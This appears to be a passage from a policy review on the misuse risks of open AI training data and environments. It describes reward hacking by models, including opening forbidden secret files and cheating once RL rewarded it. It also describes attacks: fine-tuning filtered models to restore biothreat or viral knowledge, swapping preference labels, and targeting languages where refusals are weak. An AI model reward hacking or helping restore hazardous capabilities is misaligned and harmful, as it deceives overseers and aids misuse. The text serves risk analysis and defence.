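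Signed environments address a different problem, which is that a test of the final result doesn't show how the model reached it. In Ghosh's design, the model can act only through channels that record what it does. A separate program, which the model can't reach, signs each command, each attempt to use the network and each opening of a forbidden file. After the task, a verifier with no network connection computes the reward from the signed record and the final state of the system, ignoring the model's own account of its work. Anyone with the record can recompute the reward. Before release, every grader must give full marks to two honest solutions and zero to a set of scripted cheats. The released tasks have 40 of these cheats in total.

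One task shows why the record is useful. The model has to replace a leaked access key without opening a file that holds other services' secrets. Three Claude models opened the file in 11 of 24 attempts, typically while searching the whole project for leftover copies of the old key. After Ghosh added a paragraph that repeated the rule and explained that a search counts as opening the file, none of 24 attempts broke it. The paragraph changed several things at once, so it isn't clear which helped, but the comparison suggests many of the violations were misunderstandings. Even so, a grader that looked only at the final result would have missed them, and training on it would have rewarded them.

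The method protects the reward against a cheating model. It wouldn't do much about a dishonest developer, who runs the signing program and could alter it. It also doesn't prevent exposure, since the public release includes the graders. Ghosh reports that Claude Opus 5.5 took no rewarded shortcut in 127 attempts at eight tasks. But no model has yet trained against these graders, and Ghosh accepts that a model that did might find gaps the scripted cheats don't cover.

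### Learning from accounts of misbehaviour

Later models also learn from what people write about earlier ones. Golechha and colleagues trained models on documents that imitated this kind of writing and described ways to cheat, without saying much about whether cheating was good or bad. Before any RL, this training made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B more misaligned, but had no significant effect on the two smaller models. Anthropic had found no such increase in misalignment in its own model. After training on the documents, the models rarely cheated unless the prompt encouraged it. But the two Olmo models had learned how to cheat, and both did so consistently once RL rewarded it.

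Jose and Stastny wrote about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find and fix weak tests. They hoped that training on these would work like inoculation prompting, so that a model which later learned to cheat wouldn't see itself as bad in general. The model appeared to absorb the message, since it spoke well of reward hacking and defended the view in debates. But during RL it learned to cheat faster and ended up more misaligned, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55, against 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that hadn't seen the documents. Jose and Stastny suspect that so much writing about reward hacking strengthened the model's existing link between cheating and misalignment. When they instead used documents to create a new link between reward hacking and particular ethical opinions, models that learned to cheat adopted those opinions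 as intended.

Detailed examples of cheating can also be training material. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, two open models trained on examples of exploits could find about 35% of 13 new types of exploit when asked to look for them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS 20B used exploits in about a quarter of cases, while Qwen 3 32B did so in fewer than 5%.

None of this shows that real articles about misbehaving AI have made any released model worse. Golechha and colleagues trained only on synthetic documents at that stage, and such documents made up half the text in Jose and Stastny's main experiment. Jose and Stastny's documents, about 200 million tokens, would be only 0.003% of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, and most real corpora presumably also contain a lot of text with the opposite message. Dilution doesn't necessarily remove the effect, though. When Jose and Stastny tried several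 other mixtures, the misalignment that appeared before RL did not shrink. But they also cite a study by Korbak and colleagues in which the effects of training on documents about alignment often disappeared during later post-training.

Accounts of reward hacking are still worth publishing despite this evidence, because people need them to repair environments. Full transcripts of successful attacks, such as the 3,632 from Zeng and colleagues' audit, are a harder case because they can be used both to build detectors and to train a model to cheat. Most readers of an audit need only the list of flawed tasks and a description of what went wrong. Auditors could share the transcripts with maintainers and researchers on request, or at least include a canary string when publishing them.

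## What published data and environments add to misuse

Transcripts of models cheating on coding tests are among the milder things a release can contain. A corpus can also include research on dangerous viruses, and an environment can reward a model for breaking into computers. To judge such material, people usually ask about its *marginal risk*, the danger a release adds beyond what anyone could already do without it. For data, the comparison should normally start from a world where the weights are public. Zingg and colleagues list models at every level of openness and found no notable one with open data and closed weights. So the sum is:

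risk added by data and environments = risk with weights, data and environments − risk with weights alone

Anyone with a model's weights can run it unmonitored and remove its refusals with little effort. A critic who compares a full release with no release wrongly attributes these risks to the data, when they come from the weights.

### One attacker, four releases

Suppose a small group wants a chatbot to guide it through a hazardous biology project, but the developer of the most suitable model left that subject out of its training. Training a similar model from scratch would cost $3 million, collecting and checking good text on the subject would cost $50,000, and fine-tuning an existing model on that text would cost $100. These figures are invented, but the experiments described below suggest that the last two are roughly right.

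| What the developer has released | What the group still has to do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Collect the text and train a model | $3,050,000 |
| Weights | Collect the text and fine-tune | $50,100 |
| Weights, filtered corpus and training code | Collect the text and fine-tune | $50,100 |
| All of that, plus the text the filter removed | Fine-tune | $100 |

Publishing the weights saves the group almost $3 million. The filtered corpus saves it nothing because the text it needs has been removed, though the training code might save some work. Publishing the removed text saves another $50,000, leaving a cost of $100. This smaller saving could matter more, because almost anyone can find $100, while few people with bad intentions can raise $50,100 and know which papers to collect.

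The effect of an RL environment would depend on what it rewards. School maths tasks would not change any figure in the table. An environment that scores hazardous designs against laboratory results could teach the model something no published text contains, in which case the group would get better help from the model as well as cheaper help.

If another developer has released an equally good model without any filtering, the group will use that one, and nothing in the table matters much. The group still has to do the laboratory work. If such groups usually fail at that stage, a cheaper chatbot adds little danger unless it helps with that work.

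### Models that never learned the subject

The table is based on the assumption that a model can't easily relearn what its developer left out of its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on language models trained with some data removed. The team came mainly from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, and Stella Biderman, a leading advocate of open data, had the original idea.

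Researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some with text related to biological threats and some without. The filter first checked documents for words on a blocklist, and more than 90% contained too few of them to need further review. The strictest version removed every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a small classifier to recheck the flagged midtraining documents and restore those about harmless biology. Running the classifier took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, which would cost about $5,800 at the $2 per chip-hour that Ai2 used for Olmo 3.

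The team tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to weapons work but fairly harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on it, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team set aside the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a harder format, where a model has to evaluate each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not measurably reduce their performance on unrelated subjects.

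The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on scientific text about the filtered subject. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. *Circuit breaking*, a safeguard that disrupts how a model processes a forbidden topic, wore off even when the team fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of fine-tuning on the scientific text.

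This is more than ten times better than the alternatives, but the attack is still cheap. It used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run costs about $50 if the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be harder to get. They think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help; the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. They also say that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset affects what a model learns from it, so the $50,000 in the table could be far too high or too low.

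Data filtering fails when the user supplies the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues had a Claude model write 1,000 questions, each with its answer in the abstract of a biology paper. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find the right paper, a person can use the same tool, so the model adds little. This argument is reasonable for one abstract but weaker for an agent that reads and combines several hundred papers, which a novice could hardly do alone.

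Training the models on false biology didn't help either. After the team mixed deliberately wrong documents into midtraining, the models often did better on the test, perhaps because they learned how to guess even from wrong biology.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering training data among the most durable defences for open weights and recommends combining it with others. It also notes that researchers haven't established which training content leads to which capabilities. Developers therefore remove text about dangerous subjects without knowing whether that text is the source of the dangerous capabilities.

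### Finer filters

Dropping whole documents also discards harmless text, since a news story about a greenhouse may have only one sentence on salmonella. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, fewer than those in *Deep Ignorance*. These models were too weak to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping general biology.

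After document filtering, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with one-thirtieth of the computing power. After token filtering, it did only as well as one trained with one seven-thousandth. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one wrongly described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

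The results on fine-tuning are more mixed. Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after unlearning, a technique that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. But after document filtering it took only 1.5 times as many, a far smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found with a similar method. The two studies differed in subject, model size and unlearning technique, and it isn't clear which difference explains the gap.

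In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical knowledge out of the pretraining data and also suppressed it during pretraining. They periodically ran training in reverse to make the model worse at the subject. With a 1-billion-parameter model, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as many tokens to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone.

### Viruses left out of biological models

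Filtering suits language models better than biological models because good datasets on hazardous subjects often come ready-made for biological models but not for language models. Evo 2's developers trained their DNA model without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans. ESM3-open's developers trained their protein model without viral sequences or the sequences of other agents and toxins that an official American list classes as dangerous. They also removed the model's ability to follow prompts about viruses and toxins.

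Some developers see no need for this. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a public model trained on viruses. Its developers judged the risk low, partly because only 0.2% of those viruses infect humans.

In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tried to restore Evo 2's missing ability by fine-tuning it on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans. The fine-tuned model got better at predicting twelve viral genomes it hadn't been trained on, but not significantly better than a copy fine-tuned on viruses that infect only bacteria. The team also tested whether the model could pick out mutations that help the COVID-19 virus evade antibodies. It scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The original Evo 2 did no better than guessing, and an existing specialised tool scored 0.8.

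How fast fine-tuning restores the ability seems to depend on how closely the viruses are related. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) held out one species and fine-tuned Evo 2 on others from the same genus. After less than an hour of fine-tuning on one H100 chip, the model predicted the unseen species about as well as it predicted harmless DNA of a kind it had trained on. When they held out a whole genus, much longer fine-tuning helped somewhat in one family of viruses and hardly at all in another. They also extracted some information about the effects of viral mutations from the unmodified model's internal activations. Filtering had not removed this information, although the usual tests did not detect it.

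The expertise needed for such an attack is falling. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, describes how Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, repeated the earlier experiment over a weekend in March 2026, using Anthropic's Claude Code, for about $760. Black's team had withheld its dataset. The agent noticed this and asked whether to contact the team or rebuild the dataset from public sources. Lukosiute told it to rebuild the dataset, and it did. The agent also had training code that another group had published since the first study, so openness about methods did help here. The improvement on unseen viruses was not statistically significant, though the run stopped before the model had finished learning. Righetti and colleagues think the real danger is low, because other public models are already better at some of the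 worrying tasks.

None of these attacks shows how much ability the filtering removed, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with. Maiwald and colleagues made this kind of comparison by training protein models from scratch, with and without viral proteins, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. On other proteins, filtered and unfiltered models improved equally. Much of the reduction in viral scores came from a single family of viruses, and the scores for some families barely changed.

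Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored nearly all the lost performance. For the largest model, this took at most 20 hours on one H100, or $79. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a real obstacle for much larger models. The team trained each model only once. The scores measure skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm, and no benchmark yet connects the two for models of this kind.

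When the team removed only some virus families from the training data, the models stayed bad at those families and did not learn about them from the others. If this holds more widely, restricting new measurements on a few families, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose with their Biosecurity Data Levels, could limit what models learn about those families with little effect on the rest of biology.

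Data can also cost far more than the model trained on it. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, cost about $1 million in 2021 and could cost as little as $50,000 on newer hardware. The database of structures it learned from took decades of laboratory work and about $12 billion to build. A good coding agent can save an attacker most of the training cost, but it can't reduce the cost of producing the data.

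### The corpus, the leftovers and the list

Filtering training data protects a model only while the removed material is hard to obtain, and a careless release can make it easy to get. The filtered corpus itself is fairly safe to publish. According to *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026), much of Evo 2's filtered corpus is public, including genomes of viruses that infect bacteria. Nobody can use that corpus to restore what the developers removed.

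The removed documents, however, form a fine-tuning set on the hazardous subject that someone has already sorted out of billions or trillions of tokens. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but withheld these documents. Maiwald and colleagues withheld the removed data, the weights and the fine-tuning code, even though every sequence came from a public source.

An exact list of the removed documents is nearly as useful as the text if the documents are still online. A developer who would never publish such a list on purpose can still do so by accident:

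- If the developer publishes a pool and a mix, as Ai2 does for Olmo 3, anyone can subtract one from the other. A hazard filter applied between the two leaves its catch in the difference.
- A public web crawl and the exact code of the filter together amount to a list, since anyone can run the code again.
- Token filtering can leave a marker wherever it took something out, so the published text shows where the sensitive passages were. In another version that Rathi and Radford tried, the text stays in the corpus and the training code ignores it. A full release would then include the hazardous passages, already labelled.
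- With suppression like Glarou and Jaggi's, the unwanted text is part of the training recipe. The developer has to publish it or leave a hole in the release.

The second of these applies to *Deep Ignorance*, whose filtering code and source corpus are both public. It matters little there, because the subject was a harmless stand-in. The strict filter also removed one document in twelve, most of which must have been ordinary biology, so the removed documents would be a poor guide to anything dangerous. A filter that removed only the worst few thousand documents would damage the model's general knowledge less, but those documents would be a much better guide. As filters become more accurate, developers will have more reason to keep the results private.

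Developers can easily prevent most of these leaks by running the hazard filter before assembling the pool and publishing all the data produced after that step. They could also describe the subjects the filter covers and report the share of text it removed, which would give most researchers the information they need about the model. Approved auditors could inspect the removed text.

Filtering the data would hinder some outside research. A historian of science or a vaccine researcher might have good reasons to want a model trained on the removed text, and would have to collect it again. Viral sequences are easy to collect again, which is also why filtering them out gives little protection.

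### Environments for hacking and for defence

Hands-on practice may be scarcer than text as training data for cybersecurity. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) argues that the cost of working environments holds back open-weight hacking models more directly than model size does. The independent team of seven built its own environments and collected 164,269 attempts that it could verify by running them. The team reports that the open-weight models it trained on these attempts have leading cybersecurity ability.

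If they are right about the bottleneck, publishing good environments helps attackers more than publishing another corpus of security articles would. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) presents several hundred "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden code. Each challenge runs in its own container, much like the calendar bug. Models trained on attempts at these challenges set a record for open-weight models across more than 300 tasks from three benchmarks.

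But developers can get some of this benefit without the environments. In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), language models simulate a computer system by making up a plausible reply to each command, which produces training examples without running a real system. The simulated system may behave differently from a real one, and incorrect examples are hard to identify. Still, the method works well enough that withholding a set of student-level puzzles seems to have little point.

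These papers measure scores on puzzles. None compares what real attackers could do with and without a public environment, so the real-world risk that CTF-Dojo added is unknown. Attackers also have little reason to train a model if they can download a better one, but a company that tests its clients' security may want one that runs on its own machines.

Many public environments are for training defenders. They simulate a company's network, with one program trying to break in and others trying to stop it. In *NetForge RL* (2026), for example, three defending agents must work out what the attacker is doing from simulated security logs alone. The environment comes with a statement on responsible use. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) found that some defenders trained in an environment from a public competition can handle opponents they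 haven't met before.

Simulators for training cyber defenders can usually train attackers too. According to *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (2026), CybORG is the most widely used and supports both sides, while FARLAND, from the research organisation MITRE and the US National Security Agency, trains only defenders. *Trident* (2026) used two defence simulators, one based on CybORG, to train agents that beat the defenders.

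These simulators pose less risk than they might seem to, because "attack this machine" is often a single move on a menu, and a model that learns when to choose it hasn't learned how to carry it out on a real machine. CybORG can also run on virtual machines, where the gap between choosing an attack and carrying it out is smaller. Defenders also need strong opponents to practise against, and a rule that allowed only simulators with weak attackers would mostly produce weak defences. If regulators graded the risk of environments by what the verifier rewards, most of these simulators would belong near the bottom of the scale.

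### Environments for laboratory work

Biosecurity researchers worry about laboratory skills because written instructions leave out much of what an experienced scientist knows. An environment that taught a model to do laboratory work, or to guide a novice through it, could therefore add more risk than any text. Public environments are far from teaching models to do either.

*BioVLN* (2026) trains agents to navigate a simulated biomedical laboratory and penalises them for coming too close to obstacles. *WetRobo* (2026) is a kit that lets coding agents control a real robot in a biology laboratory. With it, an agent lifted the cap off a bottle in two independent laboratories. A different kind of model, fine-tuned on demonstrations from the first laboratory, succeeded there but failed in the second.

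Training has had a clearer effect on the analysis of experiments. In *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a model with 9 billion parameters practised on simulated laboratory studies, where it analysed data with statistical software and a verifier checked its decisions. On 30 new tasks about replicating a result, its success rate rose from 58% after eight rounds of training to 72% after sixteen. On eight tasks about comparing methods, a kind the training didn't include, it fell from 17% to 13%. When the researchers added comparison tasks to the training, the success rate on that kind reached 33% to 36% in the later rounds, though progress on replication tasks became less steady. The researchers did each run only once, so the exact figures could easily change.

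If laboratory skills are this narrow, training a model in an environment for harmless work may not help it much with dangerous work, and developers could publish most such environments without much concern. But nine-billion-parameter models are small, and larger ones may transfer skills between tasks more readily. Nobody has tested whether training in a public laboratory environment makes a model better at helping a person with hazardous work. To test this safely, researchers could use a harmless organism and compare novices helped by the model before its training with novices helped by it afterward.

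### Examples that teach a model to refuse

Safety-training data is meant to prevent misuse, but publishing it can also help people misuse a model. The data consists largely of harmful requests paired with the responses a developer wants, so anyone who reads it can see which requests the developer forgot to include.

Languages are the best-studied example. A model may know a less common language well enough to answer a question in it but not well enough to recognise that the question is harmful. Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that models use largely the same internal mechanism to refuse in every language, but separate harmful from harmless requests less reliably outside English. An attacker with the training data can count the examples in each language and start with the languages that have the fewest. A defender can use the same counts to find those languages and write more examples in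 them, which other studies have found to reduce the problem.

Published safety data gives an attacker very little help with an open-weight model, because removing the refusals is easier than looking for gaps in them. The data matters more for closed models, where an attacker can only send prompts. A company may well train its closed model on public safety datasets, and outsiders can then see part of what the model learned to refuse. Attacks developed on an open model also sometimes work on unrelated models. Even so, if the gap were a language in which the model's refusals are weak, the data would save an attacker only an afternoon, because they could try thirty languages in that time. It would save more time if the gap were an odd combination of subject and wording that nobody would think to try.

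The preference pairs in Dolci that rewarded playing along with harmful fiction are one such gap. An attacker could have found them before Goodfire did and learned which kinds of fiction to use in harmful requests. But the Olmo models would have had the fault even if Ai2 had kept the data private, and other developers who might have copied Ai2's way of making the pairs now have a warning.

An attacker can also misuse a preference dataset that pairs refusals with harmful answers, by swapping the labels and training a model to prefer the harmful answers. This adds little risk if an answer is only rude or foolish. If an answer contains real instructions, the dataset is hazardous however that answer is labeled. Developers can reduce the risk by publishing the request and the refusal, and replacing the worst answers with short descriptions.

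Safety data can itself be sensitive. Erasing a subject from a model requires examples of that subject, and the same examples can be used to teach it. WMDP, for instance, includes a collection of text for making models forget about biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues used this collection to build their blocklist and then to attack their own models. It is available only to people who register, which seems sensible for a set that few people need.

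Developers can't avoid the issue by filtering harmful text out of pretraining and skipping the safety examples. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models that had seen less toxic text were sometimes easier to trick after safety training. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a few documents, and fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with anything.

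A model can, however, learn to refuse questions on a subject removed from its training data. The model Rathi and Radford trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as an ordinary model with the same refusal training, and hardly ever refused other questions. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Filtering also made the models worse at distinguishing branches of medicine, so a developer would have trouble teaching them to refuse questions on infectious disease but not on neurology.

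A fairly small experiment could measure how much public safety data helps attackers. Two teams of testers would attack the same closed model for the same number of hours, but only one team would have the public safety datasets used to train it. The company would have to disclose which datasets it used, which most companies don't do.

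## Whether published methods speed up capability development

Virus genomes and hacking tasks make up a tiny part of most releases. Nearly everything else, such as web text, maths problems and bug reports with their tests, is harmless in itself. The worry about this material is that it helps developers build stronger models sooner.

A published dataset might speed up capability development in two ways. It might help a university or a small company catch up, or it might bring forward the date of the world's strongest model. If a developer is four months behind the leader and a dataset saves it one month, the gap shrinks to three months, but the leader's next model comes out no sooner. Bostrom's concern about close races applies even if publication helps only the followers, but the concern that safety researchers will run out of time applies mainly if it helps the leaders too.

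The answer also depends on how many developers withhold their data. If a dozen similar datasets are public, one developer changes very little by withholding its own, but withholding could matter a lot if the whole field did it.

### What Tmax added

*Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) is a good test case because it compares its dataset with rival ones. The team, from Ai2 and the University of Washington, had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write 14,601 terminal tasks like those in Terminal-Bench. After repairing or dropping the faulty ones, they used the remaining 13,565 to train Alibaba's Qwen models with reinforcement learning. They published the tasks, code and trained models. The table shows scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

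| Base model | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 1.5% | 9.4% | 7.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 16.5% | 25.1% | 8.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 21.0% | 33.0% | 12.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 42.7% | 44.9% | 2.2 |

After training, the 9B model did better than Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, which scores 29.8%. It also improved at competition mathematics, from 72.2% to 93.3%, partly because it learned to use the terminal for geometry problems. A run took eight H100 servers, with eight chips each, one to two days. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs $3,000 to $6,000, plus about $3,150 to rent the sandboxes for the 9B model. The total is roughly $6,000 to $9,000, so a small group could afford an improvement this large.

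But a small group could have gotten most of this improvement without Tmax. Ivison and colleagues trained the same 9B model on twelve other public datasets and tested the results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the untrained model scores 20.5%. Training on Tmax raised the score to 29.6% (27.3% before the repairs), compared with 28.8% for the next best set and 28.4% for an earlier set called Endless Terminals. The differences among these three results are smaller than the margin of error. So if Ai2 had kept Tmax private, other developers would have lost about a point at most, compared with about nine points if all thirteen sets had been private, unless they made their own.

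Developers may not find it hard to make their own tasks. The team had Qwen 3.5 9B write and repair 3,100 tasks, and training on them raised the same model's score to 27.3%. This required the recipe, but not the published tasks or a stronger model to write them. A ban on publishing environments would therefore achieve less than it seems to if papers could still explain how to generate them.

### Who builds on whose data

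Other groups reuse published environments and sometimes improve them. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) calls the Tmax release "instrumental to this work". Yao and colleagues found that using a grading model to repair and filter existing tasks improved training. Ivison and colleagues then applied the same approach to Tmax, and the grading model rated 76.4% of the original verifiers as too weak to enforce a correct solution.

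The largest collection is from Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-3. The company's *Scaling Agentic RL* (July 2026) describes about 365,000 tasks from 23 sources, including Stanford, Princeton, ByteDance and Huawei. About 198,000 are software engineering tasks, 137,600 are web research questions and 28,600 are terminal tasks. Each source had its own harness, file formats and grading scripts, and Prime Intellect made all the tasks work through one interface.

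Prime Intellect also removed many broken tasks. For several of the software sets, it checked that the official fix passed the tests and that the unfixed code failed them. One set, Multi-SWE, shrank from 4,703 tasks to 2,232. Another shrank from 32,079 to 6,275, partly because the company removed all tasks in programming languages whose containers didn't work. Developers who train on the cleaned versions don't have to repeat this work, which may be worth more than the tasks themselves. The checks did not catch everything, though. The collection includes the original 14,600 Tmax tasks, which Prime Intellect had tested only to see that they started up properly.

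The 365,000 figure counts available tasks, including some that people use only to test models, so it doesn't measure how much anyone has trained on them. Prime Intellect also sells the computing services that run the tasks.

Model reports give better evidence that developers use published work. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared 95 sources of fine-tuning tasks and found that the best was SWE-smith, which another team had made. Fine-tuning on the paper's final set of 100,000 examples raised Qwen3-32B's average score on seven agent benchmarks from 22.8% to 44.8%. The previous best model with open data, which NVIDIA had trained from the same base, scored 40.9%.

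Raoof and colleagues also published what didn't work. Rewriting the tasks to make them harder brought no reliable gain, and the strongest model wasn't necessarily the best teacher. They ran more than 100 experiments, each using 160 chip-hours of training, for a total of at least 16,000 chip-hours. Anyone who reads the paper can avoid repeating most of those experiments.

It is harder to tell how much contributed environments improved INTELLECT-3. According to the *INTELLECT-3 Technical Report*, the 106-billion-parameter model leads models of its size and beats many larger ones. Prime Intellect had planned to train it on environments from its public hub and offered cash for the ones it most wanted. But the company also started from Z.ai's strong base model and had a large RL system of its own.

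All these examples involve developers who say what they trained on. The leading closed companies don't, and could be using any of these datasets.

### Why stronger models gain less

In the Tmax results, the strongest model gained the least. The 27B model improved by only 0.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, well within the noise. Ivison and colleagues attribute this to Qwen 3.6 already being much better than the 3.5 series.

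This might be common because, under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a task it passes every time. Gemini 3 Flash, a fast and fairly cheap Google model, solves 92% of a sample of Endless Terminals tasks at the first attempt, compared with 49% for Tmax. Even the 9B model outgrew Endless Terminals during training. By the end, it passed every attempt in so many groups, which then had to be discarded, that it needed seven times as many attempts to fill a batch. A leading model would outgrow such a set much sooner.

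Worked examples can become outdated even faster. Ivison and colleagues put together 327,000 of them, mostly from an NVIDIA dataset, and fine-tuned two models on them. The older Qwen 3 8B's score on a lighter version of Terminal-Bench rose from 7.3% to 16.4%, but the newer Qwen 3.5 9B's score fell from 41.9% to 31.3%, probably because weaker models had written many of the examples.

Leading developers also build their own environments and buy them from contractors, and Prime Intellect complains that this makes it harder for open projects to compete, according to The Decoder's *Prime Intellect launches an open platform for reinforcement learning environments*. Outsiders can't count these private environments or judge their quality. Prime Intellect's *Own Your Intelligence* mentions one custom set of 2,500 business tasks, which the company built with NVIDIA to train a Nemotron model.

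Free tasks don't remove the cost of the computing power needed to train on them. Tmax's 500 training steps used at least 128,000 attempts, about a sixth as many as Xiaomi's run for MiMo-V2.6, and Xiaomi's attempts were far longer on average. Ivison and colleagues warn that even their own recipe may be too expensive for some academic groups because it has to run so many containers at once.

This evidence suggests that public environments mostly help weaker developers, but it is indirect because nobody has published an experiment that trains a leading closed model on them. A leading company with a very strong model could also use the published Tmax recipe to generate much harder tasks than Gemini 3 Pro did, though it may well have worked out something similar already.

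### How far behind the open models are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index. In May 2026 it estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April, scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scored 159.4.

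The gap may be wider than that. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, which are harder for developers to train for, and concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The gap also varies by subject. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

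Epoch AI's earlier estimate, from October 2025, put the gap at three months and 7 points, so the gap didn't narrow while people published a great many environments. Other things being equal, it should have narrowed if those environments helped followers a lot and leaders not at all. But closed developers may have sped up for unrelated reasons, and without the public environments the open models might have fallen further behind. The best open-weight models also come mostly from companies that keep their training data private, so their progress is weak evidence of what open data can do.

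Epoch AI sorts models by whether people can download the weights, and has no separate category for models with published data. The best guide to how far fully open recipes lag is probably Lambert's judgment in June that they were about as far behind as ever. Even Tmax isn't fully open, because Alibaba hasn't published the pretraining data for Qwen.

### Anthropic and the redacted METR report

Releasing environments for small models raises little concern about speeding up capability development. Leading developers are most likely to speed up one another's work by revealing their own methods, and Anthropic recently kept some of its methods secret for this reason.

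METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Its staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The central estimate from benchmarks was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

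Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its main conclusions freely, disclose that there were redactions, and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

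The redacted public report still conveyed the main finding. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from it that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted report. However, readers of the public version lacked the evidence they would need to dispute METR's estimate, which ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis and was 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so another expert might have settled on a different number. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a further, alarming conclusion that readers must take largely on trust, which is that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating more.

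An earlier omission from Anthropic's public risk report is harder to defend. In August, that report put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version added that it was plausible the company had exceeded that factor. METR calculated 1.97 for one of the leading indicators from figures in the private report. It is hard to see how a competitor could have used an admission of uncertainty to build a better model. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

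The effect of the November redactions is unknown. If the redacted evidence shows how Anthropic gets so much research out of its models, rivals could copy the approach, most likely the other leading companies. A company that gained just a quarter of the speed-up would make fifteen months' progress in a year. That would advance the frontier, which Tmax almost certainly doesn't do. If the evidence is mostly benchmark charts, publishing it would have a much smaller effect.

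A committee of British MPs asked for the full report. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White calls the material "highly commercially sensitive" and likely to accelerate others, and accepts that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day under the same title (Byrne, 2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and pointing out that a reason not to publish something doesn't justify keeping it from a parliamentary committee.

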